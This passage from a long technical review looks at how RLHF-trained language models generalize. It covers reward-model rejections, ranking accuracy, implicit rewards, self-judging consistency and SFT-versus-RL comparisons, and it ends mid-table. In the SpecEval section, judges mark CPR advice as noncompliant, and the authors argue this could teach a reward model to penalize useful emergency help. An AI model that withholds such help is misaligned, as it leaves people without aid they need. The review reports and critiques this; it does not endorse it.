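RLHF outperformed best-of-16 on the hardest set, the opposite of what we would expect if RLHF policies tended to act against their reward models on unfamiliar instructions. But this result has at least two possible explanations. The policy may have learned habits that worked well on multi-step requests. Or the reward model may have judged those requests badly, which would directly hurt best-of-16 but not affect the finished policy. In that case, the reward model might reject many of the policy's good answers.

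The accuracy figures of 75.8% and 71.6% apply only to summarization, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Kirk and colleagues didn't investigate why the order changed between the two tasks, but they note that the training procedures differed. RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgments.

### Smaller shifts scored by another reward model

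An appendix to the paper reports experiments that are closer to a count of rejections, because a reward model scores the policies' own answers. Kirk and colleagues trained OPT models, an earlier family from Meta, with between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They divided the Reddit data in three ways and trained on one part each time:

- posts of fewer than 245 words, with longer posts for testing;
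- posts with below-median sentiment, with more positive posts for testing;
- posts from the relationships forum, with all other forums for testing.

They divided the human comparisons the same way, so neither the policies nor their reward models trained on the other part. A separate reward model then scored the summaries. According to the appendix, it was a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model trained on all the comparisons, but according to the main text, it was a LLaMA model.

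At the largest size, best-of-64 scored highest, followed by RLHF and then SFT, and this order held on the unfamiliar part of all three divisions. Larger RLHF models also had smaller gaps between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For SFT, only the division by length made much difference.

These scores don show whether a policy acted against its own reward model, because the scoring model was used only for evaluation. It was not used to train the policies, and its own training data included comparisons from both parts of the data. One system's average scores on short and long posts aren't strictly comparable because of the per-prompt constants. Comparing the short-long gap between two systems is safer, because both summarize the same posts and the constants cancel.

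The smallest models add little evidence because their reward models were too inaccurate to show whether a policy acts against accurate judgments. In a check of the training method, reward models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters reached accuracies of 48.2%, 49.8% and 53.8%, close to chance. As one would expect, best-of-64 improved on SFT only in models larger than 350 million parameters.

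### The loss of variety

RLHF made the models' summaries much less varied. When the largest OPT model summarized the same post repeatedly, its score on a measure of distinct word sequences was 0.07 after RLHF and 0.79 after SFT. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. In the instruction-following experiments, the researchers saw no meaningful differences in variety, possibly because their measures suit short answers.

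Slides for a conference talk, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, recommend RLHF for strong generalization and SFT for variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists later attempts to reduce the loss of variety, including one that replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance but gives up some alignment.

When a policy's 16 summaries are nearly identical, it is harder to tell whether the policy could have avoided a rejection, because they show little about what else it could write.

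Kirk and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 1 and found that larger penalties generally made the summaries both worse and less varied. This result is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimal policy, which approaches the SFT model as β grows, so a larger penalty would be expected to restore variety. The trained policies may have been far from that optimum, so a researcher who uses the formula to predict how many rejections the penalty should cause should first check that it fits on familiar prompts.

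### Evidence from newer models

*Nemotron-Cascade* limited RLHF to prompts like those its reward model was trained on. It found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unusual answers from the policy better. In early experiments, including math prompts in RLHF lowered performance on AIME25, a math competition benchmark, by 2%. The paper attributes the drop to unreliable rewards from the reward model.

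*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares a standard reward model with a new design called InfoRM. The two were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons, but InfoRM was much more accurate on four unfamiliar benchmarks, a difference that a test on familiar data would have missed. The paper's summarization experiment used the Reddit data for both training and testing, so it doesn't repeat the shift to news.

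*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the generalization error of an RLHF policy. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples, so halving it takes four times as much data. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that covers the important features. Results of this type usually concern new examples from the training distribution, so they give little reason to expect a policy trained on Reddit posts to do well on news articles.

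*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports figures that imply a rejection rate, but only for familiar prompts. An open reward model compared summaries of Reddit test posts from a PPO policy with those from the SFT model. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the PPO policy won 65.8% of the time, so the reward model rejected its summary in the other 34.2% of cases if there were no ties. GPT-4 preferred the SFT summary in 29.6% of cases. Judged by GPT-4's preferences, the reward model therefore correctly rejected the PPO summary in at most 29.6% of cases. The actual share could be much lower, because the win rates don't show how often GPT-4 and the reward model rejected the same summary.

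For Llama 2 7B, the reward model rejected 36.4% of the PPO policy's summaries on prompts like those used in training, and GPT-4 rejected 31.6%. These rates are already substantial, so a similar rate on news would not by itself be evidence that the change of prompts had caused a problem.

### Could someone calculate a rejection rate from these studies?

The appendix to Kirk and colleagues' paper gives average scores and win rates but no reward model scores for individual summaries, so we can't tell which summaries both the reward model and a judge would reject.

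A high rate of accurate rejection against human references can't show that RLHF failed to carry over to new inputs. In a small human check, people preferred the reference to the RLHF policy's summary in 52% of cases on Reddit and 70% on news. If the reward model scored the reference higher in those cases as often as it agreed with labelers in general, the rates of accurate rejection would be roughly 39% and 50%. The same calculation gives 45% and 50% for the SFT model, even though it never trained on the reward model's scores.

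These estimates are probably too high for the RLHF policy, because training favors summaries that the reward model overrates. The estimate for news falls to 43% if we use the 62% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found on pairs written by their RLHF policies. The margins of error are also much too wide to support a conclusion about the difference between Reddit and news.

New measurements could come from the released materials:

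- **Instruction following.** This is probably the easiest place to start, because Kirk and colleagues used existing AlpacaFarm models and published the Sequential Instructions set. A researcher could have the original reward model and human judges compare the SFT and RLHF models' answers on the familiar and unfamiliar sets.
- **Summarization with LLaMA.** Kirk and colleagues released their code and list their training settings, so someone could retrain the models if no saved copies are available. The code may need repairs. Ecosyste.ms' *facebookresearch/rlfh-gen-div issues and pull requests* lists an open report of an error in the code's LLaMA component and an open question about the version of a software library it uses.
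- **The 2020 models.** Stiennon and colleagues released code for running their 1.3-billion-parameter models and the labelers' ratings of news summaries. Where those ratings cover an SFT summary and an RLHF summary of the same article, a researcher with the reward model could count accurate rejections without collecting any new human judgments. The smaller reward model agreed with labelers on only 62.4% of news pairs, however, so many of its rejections would be wrong.

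## Does the policy itself share the reward model's judgments?

Language models trained on human preferences often give a higher probability to the answer people liked less. Many also call their own answers wrong when asked. But neither result shows that a policy's answers would score badly with its reward model. The false claim that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president illustrates how an answer's probability, the policy's own judgment of it, and its reward score can differ.

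| What disagrees | Example | Is it a rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's probabilities and the reward model | The reward model scores a certain correction above a certain confirmation, but the policy is more likely to write that confirmation. | No. The policy may usually write some other answer. |
| The policy's answer and the reward model | The policy confirms the claim, and the reward model scores a correction higher. | Yes. |
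| The policy's answer and its own later verdict | The policy confirms the claim, then calls its reply wrong when asked to check it. | No. The verdict comes from the policy, not the reward model. |

### Ranking accuracy

Chen and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had compared and calculated how likely each policy was to write each one. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which

π(y⁺|x) ≥ π(y⁻|x)

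where y⁺ is the answer people preferred. The policy doesn't have to write anything for this test, because the answers already exist.

Most of the preference-trained models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On UltraFeedback, a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, which guessing would achieve only 1 time in 24. A score below 60% is therefore less poor there than on a dataset of pairs, where guessing would succeed half the time.

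The KL penalty limits how high ranking accuracy can go. If a share α of human raters prefers y⁺, the optimal policy satisfies

π*(y⁺|x) / π*(y⁻|x) = [ π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] · [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to write the worse of two answers as the better one, and 80% of raters prefer the better one. With β = 1, the ratio of the optimal policy's probability of writing the better answer to its probability of writing the worse one is 4/100, so even the optimal policy ranks the pair wrongly. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 4¹⁰/100, or about 10,000, and the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly.

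Chen and colleagues call the result of this calculation over a whole dataset the idealized ranking accuracy. They computed it for a range of β values on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The table gives the median, with and without adjusting for answer length.

| Model | Actual | Idealized | Actual, length-adjusted | Idealized, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
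| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The models fall 19 to 59 percentage points short of the ideal. Some of this shortfall may come from the calculation, which treats the raters' votes as the true preference. A few raters can easily agree by chance, but whenever they all agree, the calculation sets α just below 1, and the ideal policy then ranks almost any such pair correctly.

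The table also compares the policies' judgments with people's, not with those of the reward models that trained them. A policy that had learned its reward model's ranking perfectly would still lose a point on any pair the reward model ranked differently from people. The table therefore can't show how much of the reward model's ranking the policy learned.

### How a policy can rank badly and answer well

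A policy could have a ranking accuracy of 0% on a prompt and still usually answer it correctly. Suppose it corrects the claim about Zuma 80% of the time, using 20 wordings with a probability of 4% each, and confirms the claim the other 20% of the time, always in the same wording. The confirmation is then more probable than each of the corrections it is paired with.

Length has a similar effect, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token answer has a probability of about 0.01, while a 40-token answer has a probability of about 0.0001. People often prefer the longer answer, which helps explain why the unadjusted scores in the table are below 50%. Adjusting for length removes the penalty on longer answers, but Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample answers from the adjusted probabilities.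 The adjusted score is therefore a less direct measure of what the policy writes.

The policy may also be very unlikely to write either answer, especially if both came from other models. If each has a one-in-a-trillion chance, we learn little about the answers users see from knowing which one the policy is more likely to write.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preference data to see how its ranking accuracy relates to the answers it writes. At several points in training, GPT-4 judged the model's answers to 500 training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The researchers suspect that training too hard on the ranking damaged writing ability the model had acquired in pretraining.

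### The reward implied by a policy's probabilities

A better way to see what a policy has learned is to measure how training changed its probabilities. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum makes this possible. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

as *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) sets out. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The remaining term, β · log(π/π_ref), is called the implicit reward. Anyone with access to a policy and its reference model can calculate it, although it has to match the reward model's ranking only if the policy is optimal.

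In the earlier Zuma example with β = 1, the reward model scored the correction 2 points higher than the confirmation, but the optimal policy still confirmed the claim 55% of the time, down from the reference model's 90%. This is a mistake under ranking accuracy because the confirmation remains more probable. But the implicit reward is log(0.45/0.1), or about 1.5, for the correction and log(0.55/0.9), or about −0.5, for the confirmation. The difference is 2, the same as the reward model's, so the policy has fully learned the reward model's judgment even though it still gives the lower-scoring answer more than half the time.

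Rafailov and colleagues used the implicit reward to train a policy without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts the implicit reward into the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

DPO adjusts the policy's probabilities until the implicit reward fits the human comparisons, and the policy doesn't need to write new answers during training. Afterward, the policy and its implicit reward model are the same network, but they can still disagree in the way the Zuma example shows.

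DPO can also reduce its loss without correcting the order of the probabilities. Let c be log(π_ref(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)), which measures how strongly the reference model leans toward the worse answer. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair falls to

−log σ(βc)

or below. The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If the reference model is 9 times as likely to write the worse answer and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.59. Small differences per token multiply over a long answer, so c can be much larger. With c = 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007.

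Their experiment used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly. The model had trained on these pairs, so unfamiliar data can't explain the failure. The proof and this experiment concern only DPO, so they don't explain the low scores of models trained with reinforcement learning.

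### Explicit and implicit rewards on the same data

Lin and colleagues tested whether a policy's implicit reward is as accurate on unfamiliar data as a separate, or explicit, reward model. They trained both from the same starting models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on the same human or AI comparisons. In the main experiment, they trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on five others.

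The explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate on familiar data, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across five settings with distribution shift, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The explicit model also did better in separate tests of prompt shift and answer shift.

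Accuracy fell much more from the change of data than from using an implicit reward instead of an explicit reward model. For example, after training on UltraFeedback with Gemma 2B, the explicit model's accuracy fell from 77.5% on familiar data to 65.6% on unfamiliar data, and the implicit reward's fell from 74.8% to 62.0%.

The difference still affected later training. Lin and colleagues used the explicit reward model and the implicit reward separately to choose the best and worst of a policy's new answers, then trained the policy on those choices with DPO. After two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

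These averages don't show how often the two kinds disagreed. With accuracies of 65.6% and 62.0%, they could have disagreed on anywhere from 3.6% to 72.4% of pairs. The DPO policies also didn't learn from the explicit model's scores in the main experiment. The comparison shows how well two networks learn from the same preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about what an RLHF policy learns from its reward model.

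### Why different wording can reverse a judgment

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how each kind of reward model calculates its score. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's hidden state for the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so what the model learns about one answer can carry over to a paraphrase.

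The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If training makes "yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, it makes other first words less likely, including "sure", which means much the same thing. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase.

The researchers demonstrated this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four replies that agreed, which they labeled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these replies perfectly. On paraphrased replies, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, which is so far below chance that they had systematically reversed the ranking.

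Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback (general chat) or RewardMATH (math problems).

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
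| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward usually did worse than the explicit model when the wording changed, but after training on chat it was about 10 points better on math and code. Lin and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. After they trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was 83.0% accurate and the implicit reward 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which also cover math and code. The two studies used different starting models and somewhat different test sets, so they don't settle which kind of reward handles a change of subject better.

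An accurate implicit reward also doesn't mean the policy can write a good answer. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to compare proposed routes through a network of points, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the same model wrote no correct routes.

Their mathematics shows why this can happen. A policy may need to raise the total probability of correct answers by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β) to score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin δ. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model wrote a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy might still write one only about once in 45 million. An implicit reward that stayed accurate on the policy's own attempts would reject nearly all of them, but only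 because the policy could rarely write a correct route.

### Asking a model to check its own answers

Many studies use one language model both to write answers and to judge them. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

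A model that always approved its own answers would look perfectly consistent, so the researchers designed tests that such a model couldn't pass. In the arithmetic test, the policy wrote one correct and one incorrect answer and then judged them. In other tests, it chose between two texts shown in random order. Guessing would give 50% consistency.

GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time, GPT-4 75.8% and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 59.9%. Consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 reached 95.3% on factual questions but only 62.0% on a task that required changing one number in an equation to reach a new total.

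GPT-4's answer and verdict disagreed in the remaining 24% of cases. Some of these came from prompts that asked for a wrong answer, which the model later approved, so 24% is not the rate at which it rejected its own best answers. Fine-tuning Alpaca-30B on cases in which its answer and verdict agreed raised its consistency from 60% to 93%. This also made both its answers and its verdicts more accurate, without using human labels.

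*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test that includes answers the model is unlikely to write. It measures the correlation between a model's probability of writing an answer and its probability of answering "yes" when asked if that answer is correct. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.76 on a test of categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal, and 0.58 on a test of synonyms in context. The most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

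Greater agreement isn't always an improvement. On the synonym test, training with RankAlign raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.77. But a measure of how well the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 77.7% to 51.1%.

The correlation also shouldn't be perfect, because some correct answers are less common than others. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers to the same question. A good judge should approve both, but a model will write "heart attack" more often.

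Their correction compares the probability of an answer when the model has to give a correct answer with its probability when the model has to give an incorrect one:

corrected score = log p(y | asked for a correct answer) − log p(y | asked for an incorrect answer)

Suppose an idealized model assigns a 90% probability to each term being correct, and never writes an answer that it judges not to fit the request. When a term fits, the model writes it 30% of the time if it is "heart attack" and 1% of the time if it is "myocardial infarction". When asked for a correct answer, the model writes the two terms with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.009. When asked for an incorrect answer, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.001. Each term is 9 times as likely under the first request as under the second, which matches the model's 9-to-1 odds that the term is correct.

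The correction assumes that a phrase is equally common in both roles, but real language models don't assign probabilities that consistently. Even so, training with the correction increased the correlation between verdicts and corrected scores by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method. The implicit reward makes a similar adjustment by dividing a policy's probability by the reference model's. How common a wording is may therefore explain part of the low ranking accuracy of preference-trained models.

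A model can also be worse than another at answering questions but better at judging answers. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark built around unsolved questions, tested judges on questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered less accurately than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers more accurately. When six judges ranked the same five models, four of the models came first under at least one judge.

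A policy's verdict on its own answer is separate from the reward used to train it, and depends on the policy's current weights and the wording of the question. Some developers use a language model's verdicts as rewards. Even then, the relevant judge is the model used in training, given the same instructions, and the finished policy may judge differently.

### Judging a model by its developer's rules

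*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules when a model from the same developer acts as judge. It used 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement. The same model then answered each prompt and judged whether its answer followed the rule.

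Anthropic's model rated 81.6% of its own answers free of violations, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Average scores from three judges, one from each developer, were similar, so the models don't seem to have rated their own answers much more leniently than the other judges did.

The researchers chose prompts that would produce both compliant and noncompliant answers, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. The developers' scores also come from different rules and judges. Google's result is especially hard to interpret because the Sparrow rules date from 2022, and Google may not have trained its later Gemini models to follow them.

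The judge also saw the rule and examples of answers that followed or broke it, while the answering model saw only the user's prompt. A model could therefore answer badly because it didn't apply a rule that it could apply when reminded. That would still be a failure to follow the rule, but it wouldn't show that the reward model used in training would have scored the answer lower.

One OpenAI rule required models to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. In one test, the judges also marked several models as noncompliant with this rule for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these answers would have helped prevent harm and that the judges read the rule too literally. A reward model trained on such verdicts could learn to penalize useful emergency advice, and its later rejections of that advice would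 be inaccurate even if every judge agreed with them.

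## Does training on rewards generalize further than training on demonstrations?

In most direct comparisons since 2025, reinforcement learning has done better than SFT on inputs unlike the training data. But SFT matches, and sometimes beats, reinforcement learning when its examples use varied instructions and show the reasoning behind each answer. In earlier tests by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF beat SFT on hard instructions, but the performance of both dropped by about the same amount on news articles.

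Most of the newer studies compute the reward with a rule, such as a check that an equation equals 24. As in the coin game, the rule stays correct when the task changes, so it would still give every failure a low score. One safety study trained with a learned reward model instead, but it used other judges to score the test answers.

### New rules for a card game and for navigation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In one, a card game, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24 and uses each card once. The prompt states how much the face cards are worth. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them.

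In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". In separate tests, the researchers kept the rules and changed the images, from black card suits to red ones and from routes in New York to routes in nine cities.

Both methods started from the same model, which already had some SFT. One copy then received more SFT on correct answers, and another received PPO with the same amount of compute. A rule determined the reward. A correct equation earned 5 points, a legal equation with the wrong total lost 1, and other errors lost up to 3. In the navigation task, a right move earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.

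| Task | Change in the test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | Relative directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | Relative directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images | Red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
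| Navigation from images | New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The navigation figures for relative directions measure accuracy on single moves, and a route takes many moves. If errors were independent, a model that got 91.8% of its moves right would complete a 10-move route about 43% of the time. With images, neither method completed more than 1% of routes. The figures for new cities seem to count whole routes, but the benchmark has only 18 routes. The figures correspond to 3 completed routes for the starting model, 2 after more SFT and 14 after RL, so the drop after more SFT is one route.

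RL improved performance only slightly under the changed card rule. The policy had up to five attempts at each hand, with a message after each failure, and still failed 85% of the time. Some of those failures probably reflect a lack of ability, because the new card values required arithmetic with numbers the model had not practiced.

Allowing more attempts per hand during training also increased RL's improvement under the new card rule, from 0.48 points with one attempt to 5.99 with 10. The SFT examples in the main comparison had no second attempts, which could have put SFT at a disadvantage. But SFT still got worse under the new rule when Chu and colleagues added examples that contained errors and feedback.

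RL depended heavily on its starting point. Without any initial SFT, the model wrote long, unstructured replies, and RL never improved them. In another run, the researchers started RL from a model they had overtrained with SFT until it got fewer than 1% of its moves right with relative directions. RL couldn't restore its performance, and the model kept applying the old rule. The training reward was correct, but the old rule earned full reward, so reading the instruction couldn't earn the policy more.

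### How much of SFT's failure comes from its data?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment with other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the moves were "up", "down", "left" and "right". For testing, the researchers renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4, and explained the new names in the prompt. After SFT on correct moves alone, the open model Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the original move names and none with the new names.

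The researchers then built a deliberately inconsistent test, in which the prompt told the model to answer with numbers but the scorer accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It had kept its skill at Sokoban and ignored the new instruction, so a lack of skill can't explain the score of zero. This is one of the clearest cases of a language model competently doing the wrong thing on changed inputs, but the model had learned by imitation, not from rewards.

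Lin, Sang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to ignore any part of the prompt that never changed, so they replaced the four words with random ones in each training example and stated what each meant. They also tried examples that showed the reasoning before the answer. The table gives the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, bigger board and two boxes | Cards, familiar | Cards, new face values (11, 12, 13) |
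|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT, answers only, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT, with reasoning and varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

Varied instructions fixed the failures on renamed moves but helped little with harder puzzles or cards with unfamiliar values. Examples with reasoning helped with both. The RL policy succeeded on 80% of hands after the card values changed, compared with 15% for Chu and colleagues' RL policy under the same change. The starting model and its practice at reasoning can evidently matter more than the choice between SFT and RL.

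The comparison probably favors SFT. The reasoning examples came from a different model, Qwen3-8B, that had been trained with RL on the same tasks, and the researchers discarded its wrong answers. The SFT models were thus imitating what RL had produced. The RL baseline was also weak in some cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, it solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles. Its reward rule gave full credit only for the move that a solver had chosen, so an equally good alternative received almost no credit. Finally, Lin, Sang and colleagues picked the training checkpoint with the best average over familiar and changed tasks, which a developer can't do without knowing what users will send.

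Two papers support the view that data and training time matter. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that performance on other kinds of task fell during SFT on long reasoning examples, then recovered and passed the original model's level. A study that stopped early would have recorded only the fall. By contrast, Lin, Sang and colleagues found that with answer-only examples, success on renamed moves rose briefly and then collapsed. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize better than RL when its data comes from a careful mixture of sources and both methods use the same number of sampled answers. The paper links the improvement to examples that cover less common ways of solving a problem.

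Results from other fields mostly favor RL. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) cites an 8-point advantage for RL over SFT on unfamiliar medical multiple-choice questions, where an answer key can supply the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that models trained with RL on outcome rewards avoided copying combinations that were frequent in the training data.

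A lead on unfamiliar inputs doesn't always mean a smaller generalization gap. For robot policies, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites success rates of about 75% for RL and 55% for SFT in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 94% and 78% in familiar ones. RL lost 19 points and SFT lost 23, so most of RL's 20-point lead was already present in familiar conditions. When the training was repeated for the paper, SFT did better than first reported but remained clearly below RL.

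### Own samples, smaller changes or a different objective?

The training formulas show where the two methods differ. SFT minimizes the average of

−log π(y|x), with y taken from a fixed set of example answers

while a basic form of reinforcement learning minimizes the average of

−A(x, y) · log π(y|x), with y written by the current policy

Here A is the advantage, the reward for an answer compared with the usual reward for that prompt. RL trains on the model's own answers, and it can make a bad answer less likely by giving it a negative A.

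Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested these differences separately in *RL's Razor*. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then used unrelated benchmarks to measure how much it had forgotten. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. RL left the model's old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar performance on the new task only by losing some of those abilities.

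The experiment on the chemistry questions compared four training methods. Three of them were GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt; "1–0 Reinforce", which trains only on the model's own correct answers; and SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

| | Trains on correct answers only | Also pushes down incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
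| **The model's own answers** | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| **Answers from elsewhere** | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The difference came from the source of the answers rather than from penalizing wrong ones. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with the SFT objective alone. When the model kept training on fresh samples of its own, its answers became much shorter and stayed accurate, but when it trained on a fixed dataset, they shortened only a little and accuracy fell substantially. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also attributes most of RL's better generalization to training on the model's own answers.

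Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training on a model's own answers helps because it keeps the model close to where it started. They illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd by answering with a digit, where any even digit is correct for an even image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network sees a 4 and initially answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 19%, "0" 1% and an odd digit 20%. Keeping only its correct answers and rescaling gives "4" 75%, "8" about 24% and "0" about 1%. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. An SFT dataset might instead label every even image "0". A network that learned this would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be log(1/0.01), or 4.6.

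The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward of 0 or 1, RL converges to the closest policy among those that always succeed. In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for several measures of change in the weights. For the language models, it explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether RL causes less forgetting because it keeps the model close to where it started or because it trains on the model's own answers. They calculated the set of correct digit labels that would move the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. A model can therefore keep its old abilities without training on its own samples, as long as the examples don't move it far from where it started.

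However, this evidence concerns forgetting, not performance on changed versions of the training task. Lin, Sang and colleagues tested whether staying close to the starting model helps with changed instructions by adding penalties for moving away from it during SFT. The penalties helped with renamed moves, but less than varied instructions did, and could somewhat reduce performance on familiar and harder puzzles. Their best SFT models learned from another model's reasoning, so a model doesn't need to train on its own samples to generalize well.

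Staying close to the starting model can also preserve its errors. If the starting model tends to confirm a user's false claim that Jacob Zuma is still president, a policy that stays close to it on such prompts will too, even if the reward model scores a correction higher.

### A safety comparison with a learned reward model

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, used a setup closer to ordinary RLHF because their reward came from a learned model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to handle harmful requests safely. For SFT, they used several datasets of safe reasoning, including STAR-1. For RL, they took the prompts from STAR-1, let the model write its own answers, and applied a KL penalty.

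Two benchmarks measured safety. A different reward model scored answers to AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o judged how often the model refused on AIR-Bench, which covers 314 kinds of risk. GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME24 (competition math) measured whether the model could still reason.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME24 |
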